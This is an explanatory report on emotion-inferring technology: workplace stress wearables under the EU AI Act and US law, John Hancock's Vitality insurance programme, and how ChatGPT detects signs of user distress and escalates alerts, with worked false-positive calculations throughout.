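The ban takes an option away from employees who want to be monitored, such as someone with bipolar disorder who might trust a good occupational health team and welcome its warnings. However, the Act does not stop people from using AI for personal purposes, so this employee can still wear their own device and show the results to a doctor. The ban also protects colleagues who do not want to be monitored. If 45 people in a team of 50 accept a stress band, their manager may suspect the other five of hiding something.

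Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked American workers what they think of emotion AI, the researchers' term for software that infers emotions, moods and similar states. *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* analyses written answers from 395 adults recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Of these, 289 came from a sample that matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. The other 106 were people of colour, transgender or non-binary people, or people with experience of mental illness, added because the researchers thought these groups might face greater risks.

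Participants first rated how comfortable they would be with 28 imagined uses of emotion AI by an employer. The uses combined 14 purposes, such as diagnosing mental illness early, with two sources of data (speech or writing, and images of the face). Participants then described in their own words the benefits and risks they saw.

About 31% mentioned more support for their health, 16% earlier detection of illness and 11% safety. But 32% saw no benefit to themselves, 51% raised privacy concerns, and 33% feared unfair decisions about their jobs. People raised these topics without being asked about them, so the 89% who did not mention safety may not have doubted that benefit. The scenarios had described only potential benefits, which makes the number of worries more striking.

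One respondent, a full-time employee, wrote that any employee consent would be "largely illusory". The phrase describes the problem well, but it is one man's opinion. The survey had no questions about consent and no scenarios involving wearables. Its definition of an emotional state was also broader than the EU's, because it included fatigue and attentiveness.

### A call centre and a classroom

The most detailed account of consent in practice comes from a call centre. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each in 2021. Six knew that their employer used software to infer their emotions or similar states, and the other nine imagined how they would react to such software.

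One of the six worked in customer service, where the employer analysed webcam recordings to track employees' emotions. He was the only one who described being asked for consent. He said employees had to sign a document or lose their jobs, and one colleague who was unwilling to sign had to leave. The employer used the emotion data in performance reviews. After one review suggested that a colleague was dissatisfied with the job, managers began to doubt whether that person was "up to the role". Staff complained about the system only face to face, so that the company would not record what they said.

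Another interviewee, a healthcare aide, said a system had flagged a colleague's negative emotions at work. The colleague had not told her employer she was pregnant, but felt forced to reveal it to explain the readings. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit. The software may have been right that she felt unwell or unhappy. Better accuracy would not have prevented the harm, which came from the employer treating a feeling as a performance problem.

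Fifteen interviews can't show how common such cases are, and nobody checked these accounts with the employers. The systems that participants described in most detail analysed faces and voices, which people can control to some extent. A teacher in the study learned to lower her voice and watch her expression so that the software would not detect stress. Hardly anyone can control their sweat or pulse this way, so a wristband would remove a defence that these workers relied on. Wearing one might also cause the state it was meant to detect. One participant expected her blood pressure to rise from anger at having to wear the equipment.

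Children have even less power to refuse. In 2019 a primary school in Xiaoshun, a town in eastern China, had pupils wear headbands made by BrainCo. Electrodes on the forehead and behind the ears recorded EEG, and software turned the signal into an attention score. A light on the front changed colour with the score to show the teacher who was supposedly distracted. The scores also went to the teacher's computer and to parents. After video of the classroom spread online and caused an outcry, the local education authority suspended the trial.

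Movement disturbs EEG, especially when a device has only a few electrodes. If a child was concentrating hard but moved because their forehead itched, the device's light could mark them as distracted in front of the whole class, and their parents might ask about it that evening. Parents normally consent for a child, and here they were also among those receiving the scores.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. It may track where students look during an online exam, as long as the software does not also infer anxiety or arousal. Attention is not obviously an emotion, so the maker of a headband that reported only "focus" might contest the Commission's interpretation.

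### What employers could gain

Employers have good reasons to be interested in wearables, most of them unrelated to emotions. The British Safety Council's *AI-powered wearables* describes belts, sensors, exoskeletons and smart tags that companies use to prevent strain injuries and collisions between forklifts and pedestrians. The ban doesn't affect these devices or others that warn of toxic gas or overheating.

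There is limited evidence that such devices prevent accidents. Mendes and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and found that wearables were often very accurate at detecting hazards such as bad posture, heat stress, fatigue and falls. Some studies also showed that exoskeletons and smart garments reduced muscle strain, perceived fatigue or heat load, though the results varied. But most of the studies were short or took place in controlled conditions, and the reviewers found no consistent evidence of a lasting reduction in accidents.

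That does not mean the devices fail, because serious accidents are rare at any one workplace and a study would need many workers and several years to detect a reduction. The devices may also add risks. According to the review, too many alerts can make workers less aware of their surroundings, people may rely too much on automated systems, and exoskeletons can affect balance. The review also found that worries about privacy and surveillance make workers less willing to wear the devices, so a company that adds stress tracking to a gas detector may end up with fewer people wearing the detector.

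The case for monitoring wellbeing at work is stronger than critics sometimes suggest. Work is a major source of stress, and many people don't tell a manager when they are struggling. One participant in the Michigan survey hoped that a system would alert his employer when he was burnt out and needed help. Another, who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, liked the idea of software detecting a relapse before they noticed it themselves.

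However, an employer would be acting on inferences that are usually wrong. Of the 116 office workers whom the hypothetical wristband in the first section flagged as becoming depressed, 98 were not. Offering help to all 116 might do little harm if it stayed private. If their managers saw the list, 98 people could miss a promotion because of an illness they never had, and the 18 who were becoming depressed could miss one too. An employer can use an anonymous survey to find out which departments are overworked without identifying anybody, and it costs far less.

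It is unclear how many employers already use emotion AI. Nazanin Andalibi, who worked on both Michigan studies, wrote in The Conversation that more than half of large US employers do. Her earlier paper with Roemmich and Schaub cites a similar figure as an industry forecast for 2024, so her figure may reflect vendors' expectations rather than a count of employers.

### Enforcement and later changes

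National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. A case from before it took effect may suggest how a regulator would reason. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank under the GDPR over software that analysed recorded customer service calls, including the emotions of callers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and said that employees' interests needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position. It did not class the voice data as biometric.

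Under the AI Act, a regulator would not need to weigh the employees' interests against the bank's, because the ban does not depend on that balance. But the Commission says that a call centre may track its customers' anger or impatience, for example to help staff deal with angry callers. On a recorded call, the same software could easily analyse the employee's voice as well as the caller's. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function.

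The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left the ban on inferring emotions in place. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the amendment rolled back nothing that was already in force. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists two new prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and material depicting child sexual abuse.

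The amendment did delay the rules for emotion recognition outside work and education, which the Act classes as high-risk but does not ban. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. The rules for emotion recognition are delayed by 16 months, to December 2027.

The delay affects ordinary buyers of smartwatches. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 treat smartwatch AI as high-risk if it detects feelings from data such as heart rate. Makers of high-risk systems must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. If the final guidelines keep this approach, a company that sells a stress score in Europe may have to publish an error rate, which the FDA's wellness policy does not require. That would give companies an incentive to say that their score measures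 "recovery" or "strain" rather than a feeling. The law firm Hogan Lovells already advises care in deciding whether an inferred state is an emotion.

Delivery riders and other people who work through apps have broader protection. A separate EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, bans platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban is not limited to biometric data and has no medical or safety exception. Member states may also go further than the AI Act for other workers, for example by removing its medical exception.

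### American law

The United States has no comparable federal ban. The closest equivalent is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from using lie detectors and does not let employees waive that protection. The law covers devices that analyse stress in the voice only if someone uses the results to judge honesty, so it does not cover a wristband that reports stress for wellbeing purposes.

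The main limit on workplace wearables is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). A covered employer may not require a medical examination of any employee, disabled or not, unless it is "job related and consistent with business necessity" or an exception applies. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, applied this rule to wearables in a December 2024 fact sheet, *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws*.

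According to the fact sheet, an employer that uses wearables to collect information about someone's physical or mental condition may be conducting a medical examination. The fact sheet lists EEG as an example of diagnostic testing. Exceptions cover testing that federal safety rules require, some public safety jobs such as policing, and voluntary health programmes. Employers must keep any medical data from wearables separate and confidential.

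EEOC guidance from 2000 lists factors for deciding whether a test is a medical examination, including whether it reveals an impairment and whether it measures a person's physiological response to a task. Under the guidance, a psychological test is medical if it can identify a mental disorder, but not if it measures only traits such as honesty. A depression flag would therefore almost certainly count as a medical examination. A stress score measures a physiological response but doesn't identify a disorder, so a court could rule either way.

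The exception for voluntary programmes makes consent relevant again, and American regulators have struggled to define "voluntary". In 2016 the EEOC allowed employers to offer incentives of up to 30% of the cost of an individual employee's health insurance. A federal court ruled in 2017 that the agency had not justified that figure, and the rule on incentives lapsed at the start of 2019. The EEOC proposed a much stricter limit in January 2021 but withdrew it within weeks.

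The fact sheet also explained how wearable data could lead to discrimination. An employer might infer from heart rate and temperature that a woman is pregnant and put her on unpaid leave, or fire someone for a high heart rate caused by a heart condition. An employer might also penalise workers with dark skin because a sensor is less accurate for them. The pregnancy example closely resembles what the healthcare aide told the Michigan researchers.

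The EEOC has since withdrawn the fact sheet, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The law firm links this to an executive order requiring federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact claims, which allege that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close every investigation based only on disparate impact by the end of the month.

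The withdrawal did not change the ADA, so the limits on medical examinations still apply. Workers harmed by inaccurate sensors lose the most. If a wristband overestimates stress in people with dark skin and a company uses the scores for promotions without meaning to discriminate, the affected employees now have to sue without the agency's help. They would need error rates by skin colour, which the company may never have measured.

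The table compares how the two systems would probably treat the same devices.

| Use at work | EU AI Act | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness band for lorry drivers | Outside the ban | Allowed if job-related and necessary |
| Compulsory stress scores for office staff | Banned | Banned if a court considers them a medical examination |
| Stress scores in a voluntary wellness programme | Banned if the employer sees them | Allowed, with confidentiality |
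| Stress alerts for people handling dangerous chemicals | Allowed under strict conditions | Allowed if job-related and necessary |
| Software that flags depression in staff | Banned | A medical examination, allowed in a voluntary programme |
| Webcam software that infers mood | Banned | Mostly unrestricted |

State laws add some protection, but many rely on notice or consent. New York requires employers to give written notice if they monitor phone calls, email or internet use. Illinois requires a written release before a company collects fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of face geometry. Employers there can make signing the release a condition of employment, so a form like the call centre's could be valid. The Illinois law does not list pulse or skin conductance, so an employer would not need a release under it to collect them.

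## Insurers: John Hancock's Vitality programme and data outside health privacy law

American life insurers, unlike employers, don't need a business reason to demand medical information. They can question applicants about their health, read their medical records with permission, and charge more or refuse cover because of what they find. A wrong inference could therefore cost someone money for decades. The best-known insurance programme that uses wearables is Vitality, from John Hancock, a Boston life insurer owned by Canada's Manulife. Members earn no points for a stress or mood score under its published rules, but American law would not prevent a life insurer from using such a score.

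### What earns a discount

John Hancock launched Vitality in 2015 and extended it to all its life policies in September 2018. *No Fitbit, no insurance* (2018), a Reuters report republished by the World Economic Forum, said that the company would sell only policies that track health data through wearables and phones. Many readers took this to mean that customers would have to wear a tracker. In a reply printed in the privacy blog post *John Hancock will include fitness tracking in all life insurance policies*, the company said that participation was voluntary and wearables were "completely optional".

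John Hancock now offers two versions of its Vitality programme. Vitality GO is free and doesn't affect the premium. Vitality PLUS usually costs $2 a month and can cut premiums by up to 25%. Members collect points over a year and reach Silver status at 3,500, Gold at 7,000 and Platinum at 10,000. For one type of policy, John Hancock's *JH Producer Guide* for agents lists yearly cash back of 5%, 10% and 15% of the premium for the three levels.

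The table shows what a wearable can contribute, according to John Hancock's *Apple Watch Program* and John Hancock's *Sleep and Meditation*.

| Reading | What counts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 or 15,000 in a day | 20 or 30 a day |
| Heart rate | 60% of maximum for 30 or 45 minutes | 20 or 30 a day |
| Active calories | A threshold based on sex, height and weight | 20 or 30 a day |
| Sleep | 7 to 9 hours | 5 a night, up to 900 a year |
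| Meditation | 10 minutes a day | Up to 200 a year |

A member can do well in the programme without a wearable. John Hancock's *Healthy Engagement Rider*, a specimen of the New York add-on contract for Vitality PLUS, includes the 2016 points schedule. A non-smoker whose weight, glucose, cholesterol and blood pressure were all in the healthy range earned 5,500 points for those results, and could reach Gold with health questionnaires, a flu jab and a dental check.

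Stress and mood can still affect the discount indirectly. Depression often changes how much people move and sleep, so someone who became depressed could earn fewer points even if no one inferred the depression. Members who get an Apple Watch through the programme pay $25 and then monthly instalments. The instalments fall to zero if a member earns 500 points a month, equivalent to 25 days with 10,000 steps. A member who moved less because of depression could therefore pay more for the watch.

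Some of the linked devices calculate stress. Manulife promotes the WHOOP band to members of its Canadian programme as a tracker of strain, stress and recovery. It isn't clear how much of this data an insurer can see. Oura, whose ring also works with the programme, says that John Hancock receives no individual health data from it. Whoever awards points for seven hours of sleep must know that the member slept that long, and this may be Vitality, the separate company that provides the programme. Manulife describes a separation of this kind in Canada.

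John Hancock's *Privacy Policy* seems to suggest otherwise. Its notice for Californians answers "yes" to collecting two categories of data, one that includes "sleep, health, or exercise data" and another, inferences, that includes psychological trends. But these descriptions follow the wording of California's privacy law, and the company gives one answer per category. Its use of voiceprints to identify callers would be enough to require a "yes" for the first category.

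### What the insurer promises

In the New York rider, John Hancock promises never to use a member's status, or medical information given to the programme, to change the member's risk class or refuse to reinstate a lapsed policy. On its website, the company says only that it will not use the information as the "sole basis" for refusing reinstatement.

Neither promise covers claims or new applications. Someone who wants more cover later has to apply again, and John Hancock's *Summary Prospectus for New Investors* (2024) explains that the company then gathers the information it needs and assigns a risk class. Eligible members can get Galleri, a blood test for cancer, through the programme. John Hancock's *Helping our customers live longer, healthier, better lives* (2024), slides for state insurance legislators, warns that members may have to disclose the result when they apply for insurance,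 which could affect the price and whether they get cover at all. An insurer could ask about a watch's depression alert in the same way.

The company can also change the points rules, though in New York it can normally do so no more than once a year. The 2016 schedule excluded heart rate readings from wrist devices, but the current one accepts them from an Apple Watch. The company could use the same procedure to start rewarding a low stress score. A member who objected could cancel the rider and keep the credits already earned, but could not get the rider back.

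Small sensor errors can already cost members money. Suppose a member has 6,300 points from other activities and needs 140 nights of seven to nine hours' sleep to reach Gold. If her ring wrongly records only 100 such nights, she finishes with 6,800 points, which is Silver. She then gets 5% cash back instead of 10%, a loss of $100 on a $2,000 premium. If she notices the error in time, she could avoid the loss by using the sleep challenges in the programme's app instead.

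On a permanent policy, which lasts for life, the loss continues for longer. In simplified form, the New York rider calculates:

credit = cost of insurance charge × sum over past years of (rate for that year's status × fading factor)

The fading factor is 100% in the year the member earns the status and falls by five percentage points a year, reaching zero after 20 years. The 20 factors add up to 10.5, so an error that costs a member $100 of credit in the first year costs $1,050 in total if the underlying charge stays the same.

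### Where health privacy law stops

HIPAA, the 1996 federal health privacy law, applies to health plans, most doctors and hospitals, the clearing houses that process their bills, and contractors that handle data for any of them. It does not apply to a company that sells watches to the public, so it protects a heart rate recording in a cardiologist's files but not the same recording on the watch maker's servers.

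HIPAA does not bind life insurers either. Applicants usually sign a form that allows clinics to release their records, and HIPAA does not cover the insurer's copy. That copy falls under state insurance rules and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial privacy.

How an insurer may use the information depends on the type of insurance. Since 2014, companies selling health insurance to individuals and small employers have been allowed to vary prices only by age, location, family size and tobacco use. Employers' health plans may not charge a worker more for being ill, though they may offer wellness rewards. But companies selling life, disability and long-term care insurance may set prices and refuse applicants based on health.

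State laws generally require life insurers' price differences to reflect expected costs. Because this requirement applies to group averages, a crude indicator can meet it and still be wrong about most of the people it marks as risky.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force since March 2024, closes part of the gap. It covers health information that software infers from other data, so a depression flag based on step counts would qualify. A company needs consent to collect more than its product requires, separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorisation to sell them. Consumers can sue over violations. But the act exempts data that financial privacy law or the state's insurance privacy rules already govern. It therefore restricts a watch maker from sharing the flag, but offers little protection once an insurer has it.

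The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' email addresses and answers about their mental health with Facebook and other advertising platforms after promising to keep such data private. Many of the FTC's health data cases involve broken promises. The FTC would have a weaker case against a watch maker that clearly told buyers it sold their stress scores to insurers.

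### How an inference could reach an insurer

Customers often share data with insurers themselves. In the Vitality programme, this is documented for steps and sleep, but not for inferences about mood. Applicants must also answer the insurer's questions truthfully, so a watch alert may reach an insurer because the application form asks about it.

In 2018 West Virginia's health plan for public employees intended to charge people $25 more a month if they did not earn enough points in Go365, an activity-tracking app from the health insurer Humana. It withdrew the penalty amid protests that led to a statewide teachers' strike. A health insurer could not have used the data to raise one teacher's premium for being ill. The bigger worry is that data from a workplace wellness programme could reach a life or disability insurer, though no such case has been widely reported. John Hancock lists employers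 and consumer reporting agencies among its sources of personal information, but the term also covers details such as job titles and addresses.

Data brokers already sell insurers information about health. In 2007 the FTC settled with two companies, Milliman and Ingenix, that sold people's prescription histories to insurers without meeting the notice requirements of credit reporting law. An insurer that sees a prescription for antidepressants can infer depression, sometimes wrongly, since doctors also prescribe them for pain and poor sleep. In 2023 Joanne Kim of Duke University reported that 11 data brokers were willing to sell data on Americans' mental health. It is unknown whether any life insurer has bought inferences from a wearable.

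The closest parallel is General Motors' Smart Driver feature, which recorded habits such as hard braking and late-night driving. According to the FTC, the company signed drivers up through a misleading process and sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices and refuse cover. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 on a driver near Seattle whose premium had risen by 21% and whose file listed 640 trips. The FTC's final order, in January 2026, bars the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

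Hard braking has the same weakness as skin conductance, because its meaning depends on circumstances the insurer can't see. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child gets the same mark as one who brakes hard because they were texting.

Courts have also admitted data from the body into disputes over money. In 2021 a federal judge in Missouri ordered a man suing the maker of his hip implant to hand over his Fitbit data, because the data could show how well he walked. An Ohio case came closer to a dispute over what such data show. After a house fire in 2016, prosecutors charged the owner, Ross Compton, with arson and insurance fraud, partly because a cardiologist who had reviewed his pacemaker data doubted his account of carrying belongings out of the house. Compton died before that conclusion could be tested at trial. John Hancock states in its privacy notice, *Our Privacy Commitment to You*,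 that it may disclose personal information in response to subpoenas and court orders, as any company must.

### What a wrong flag could cost

In the mood section's screening example, a watch with the most favourable published accuracy flagged 1,028 of 10,000 adults for depression, and 672 of them did not have it. Suppose one of the 672 is a woman of 40. She goes to her doctor, who finds no depression and writes in her notes that her watch had raised an alert. Six months later she applies for a 20-year life policy with a standard price of $2,000 a year and signs the form that releases her records.

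Life insurers commonly raise the premium in steps of about 25% for applicants with health risks. If the insurer treats the alert as a warning sign and adds one step, she pays $500 more a year, or $10,000 over the 20 years. A careful underwriter would read the doctor's conclusion and ignore the alert, but software that searches records for the word "depression" might still count the alert against her.

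The flagged people are much more likely than other adults to have depression, which is associated with earlier death, so as a group they would probably cost more to insure. The surcharge could therefore meet a legal test based on averages, even though two-thirds of the people paying it would be healthy.

A claim could fail too. Suppose the application asks whether she has had symptoms of depression in the past five years, and she answers no. If she dies within the first two years of the policy, the insurer can usually investigate her application and cancel the policy over an incorrect answer that affected its decision, in some states even if the mistake was honest. Her husband would have to argue that a watch alert is not a symptom. Most policies also exclude suicide during roughly the same period, so if it was unclear whether she meant to die, as after an overdose, the insurer could use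 the alert as evidence against the family. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has publicly reported a life insurer refusing a claim because of a wearable's inference.

She has several rights to see and correct the information, but they suit wrong facts better than wrong inferences:

- **Her doctor.** Under HIPAA she can read her notes and ask for a change, but the doctor may refuse if the record is accurate. It is accurate, because the watch did raise an alert. She can add a statement of disagreement.
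- **A consumer reporting agency.** If an insurer charges more because of an agency's report, it must tell her and name the agency. The agency must investigate a dispute, usually within 30 days, and delete what it can't verify. But it may verify the flag by asking the watch maker, which will confirm that its software produced it.
- **The insurer.** About a third of states, including California and Massachusetts, have laws that let her learn the reasons for the decision, see the information behind it and ask for a correction. If the insurer refuses, she can file her own statement.
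- **The watch maker.** California gives her a right to correct inaccurate data. Washington's health data act has no such right, but it lets her have the data deleted.

It would help her most if the watch maker deleted the data, provided she asked before anyone else had a copy. Few people use these rights. John Hancock reported one access request, four deletion requests and no correction requests from Californians in 2023. The company reserves the right to delete disputed information instead of correcting it, which would be the better result for a false depression flag.

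### Whether members become healthier

There is a good case for rewarding activity. In a 2022 *Lancet Public Health* analysis of 15 studies with about 47,000 adults, the quarter who walked most were about half as likely to die during the studies as the quarter who walked least. Illness also makes people walk less, so extra steps can't explain the whole difference.

John Hancock (2018) announced that incentives combined with an Apple Watch had raised members' activity by more than 30%, citing a RAND Europe study of over 400,000 Vitality members in three countries. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and members who chose a watch with payments tied to exercise were probably already keener to exercise.

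The company's own health figures have the same problem. *John Hancock's Vitality builds a decade of success on living well* (Bailey, 2025) reports that 52% of members lowered their blood pressure to healthy levels, against 25% nationally. But people choose to join, and someone with an unusually high reading one year will often have a lower one the next without doing anything. John Hancock also advertises that 89% of members saw savings. That figure counts anyone who reached Silver at least once and leaves out policies that have ended.

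A randomised trial at the University of Illinois shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif offered a workplace wellness programme to some of nearly 5,000 employees and found no significant effect on medical spending. Before the programme started, the employees who chose to join were spending less on medical care than those who did not.

John Hancock's chief executive, Brooks Tingle, told Bailey that engaged members are dying at lower rates but that the company needs thousands of outcomes before it can publish definitive results. Those results will be hard to interpret unless the company accounts for differences between people who joined and people who didn't. Tingle is more persuasive about the company's motive. A life insurer collects and invests premiums for longer when customers live longer, so it has a financial interest in their health that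 an advertiser buying the same data would lack.

### What it costs to decline

At the launch, the company's president, Michael Doughty, said there was "no such thing as a negative point", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *John Hancock Goes For The Consumer Wellness Data*. A member with high cholesterol gets no credit. Whether that is a penalty depends on what happens to the standard price.

Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $2,000 a year, and half of them join a programme that gives them an average discount of 10%. The insurer then collects $100,000 less each year. If the programme extends members' lives enough to make up the difference, the standard price can stay the same for people who decline. If it doesn't, the insurer has to raise the standard price to about $2,105 to collect the same total. Members then pay about $1,895, and customers who declined to share their data pay about $105 more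 than before.

The discount may also work mainly by attracting people who were already healthy. A lawyer quoted by InsuranceNewsNet expected this, and Mapp, in *John Hancock's Bargain*, described the programme at its launch as a way to price more accurately. In that case, customers who decline are less healthy on average, and the insurer has reason to charge them more. A healthy person who declines because they dislike being tracked would pay the same higher price. Each healthy person who joins makes refusal look more like a sign of poor health, which puts pressure on others to join. The law professor Scott Peppet warned in 2011 that privacy could unravel in this way.

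John Hancock's terms contain a milder version of the problem. Some of its fixed-term policies include the cost of Vitality PLUS in the price, so a customer who never opens the app still pays for it.

For now, people who dislike the terms can buy from another company. Tingle told Bailey that he was "frankly disappointed" that more insurers had not copied the programme. If most of them did, refusing to take part would become much more expensive, and it would matter much more whether insurers gave points for a walk or for a low stress score.

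## AI systems that watch for signs of distress

Chatbots can infer a person's state from what they write, much as wearables do from pulse, sweat or movement. OpenAI's ChatGPT already does this for hundreds of millions of people, who face the same questions as wearable users about how often the inference is wrong, whether they agreed to it and who else finds out. Researchers have also begun connecting smartwatches to language models like ChatGPT's, so that software could offer support before anyone asks for it.

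### What OpenAI has counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column of the table applies its percentages to the 800 million weekly users OpenAI announced that month.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
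| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improve. The 0.15% estimate for suicide counts people whose conversations contain explicit signs. Some of them may be writing fiction or worrying about a friend, and the estimate misses people in danger who type nothing about it.

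Very few people who show signs of planning suicide die that week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a September 2025 interview that as many as 1,500 people a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before taking their own lives, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. He took a tenth of the world's roughly 15,000 weekly suicides rather than studying conversations. If his figure and the rough count of users who show signs of planning are both right, about 800 people show those signs for each one who dies. Many of the 800 need help, but a call from a friend would suit nearly all of them better than a visit from the police.

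### How often a flag would be right

Suppose a detector looks for the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among a million users, 1,500 show the signs, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. Only about 12% of its flags are correct.

The 0.15% is OpenAI's published estimate. The 90% and 99% are assumptions, because the company gave neither rate for its detection software. The result depends heavily on the second one:

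| Assumed specificity | Correct flags per million users | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

OpenAI's software may well do better than the first row. If 0.15% is the share of users that the software flagged, its false flags cannot exceed 0.15% of users, so its specificity must be at least about 99.85%. But the company may have reached that figure by correcting a larger raw count, for example by having people check a sample. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of real cases means tolerating some false positives, much as in testing for a rare disease.

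A detector can have high overall accuracy and still miss signs of distress, because those signs are rare. According to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a lawsuit against OpenAI says that the company's moderation technology detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Since 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

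The big advantage of a text detector over a stress score is that a person can read what triggered it. Human review can remove most false flags before any alert leaves the company, so alerts should be correct far more often than the original flags. But reviewers also discard real cases. An expert who checked the flags from the behind-the-ear seizure electrodes removed nearly all the false ones, but also more than half of the real seizures.

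### From a flag to an alert

ChatGPT responds to distress in two ways. The first is within the conversation. OpenAI trains the model to show empathy and suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Suggesting one by mistake does little harm, because a user who doesn't need the number can ignore it.

A system can also involve other people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, that analyse what users write and how they behave. When these tools flag an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation.

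OpenAI has changed how it responds to flagged conversations several times since August 2025, when its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described its first approach. Reviewers could then report imminent threats against other people to the police, but the company did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced alerts to the parents of teenagers. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar option for adults, who can nominate one person to receive an alert. Since July, OpenAI has also told parents when it bans a teenager's linked account for violence, according to Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026).

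| Response | Who learns of it | Human review first | Does OpenAI promise to warn the user beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line in the chat | The user | No | Not applicable |
| Self-harm alert for a teenager | One linked parent or guardian | Yes | No |
| Self-harm alert for an adult | A contact the user chose | Yes | Yes |
| Police report over a threat to others | Police | Yes, with further investigation | No |

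Neither kind of self-harm alert includes the conversation. The parent or contact learns only that a serious concern about self-harm came up, and receives links to advice on how to respond.

### How reviewers cope

Across 800 million users, the detector with 99% specificity would produce about nine million flags a week. If each took five minutes to read, OpenAI would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Even with 99.99% specificity, the detector would produce 1.2 million flags a week, most of them correct, and reviewing them would take about 2,400 people.

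OpenAI describes its review team as small. Reviewers presumably see only a fraction of the conversations with worrying signs, so the software that ranks the flags must handle most cases without human review. The company aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour.

That target looks ambitious given what people who have seen the work describe. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a handful of people must work through millions of messages and are falling behind. One woman who did the job felt she was reading people's diaries for a living. This also raises a problem of consent, since few people typing late at night expect someone to read their messages.

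### Missed cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised stronger protections, including alerts to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested it with adults posing as teenagers. The institute reports in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no parent got an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester posing as a 13-year-old who talked for 15 minutes about hurting herself, another who wrote of planning her death, and conversations that went on for an hour.

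Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the total in its title, so the two alerts presumably came from other accounts. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts.

The test has weaknesses. Reviewers may have read some of the chats and correctly decided that nobody was in danger, and disordered eating is not among the triggers OpenAI lists for an alert. But if 12 of the accounts contained a conversation that warranted an alert, a system that caught one case in five would have missed all 12 only about 7% of the time. Parents who rely on these alerts should assume that they miss most cases until OpenAI publishes evidence that they don't.

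The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the original parental controls, and one of its directors called them a good starting point.

Software can also detect signs of distress without the person getting any help. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, the company's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI had no system to alert his parents. The company denies that it caused his death. It has since reported that a court combined mental health cases over ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to file more. Several states have also demanded information about the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated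 Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

A similar case involved a threat to others. In June 2025 OpenAI's software and reviewers flagged an account belonging to an 18-year-old in British Columbia. The company banned the account but did not contact the police because the case fell short of its threshold for doing so. Eight months later, Canadian police allege, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and injured about 25, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

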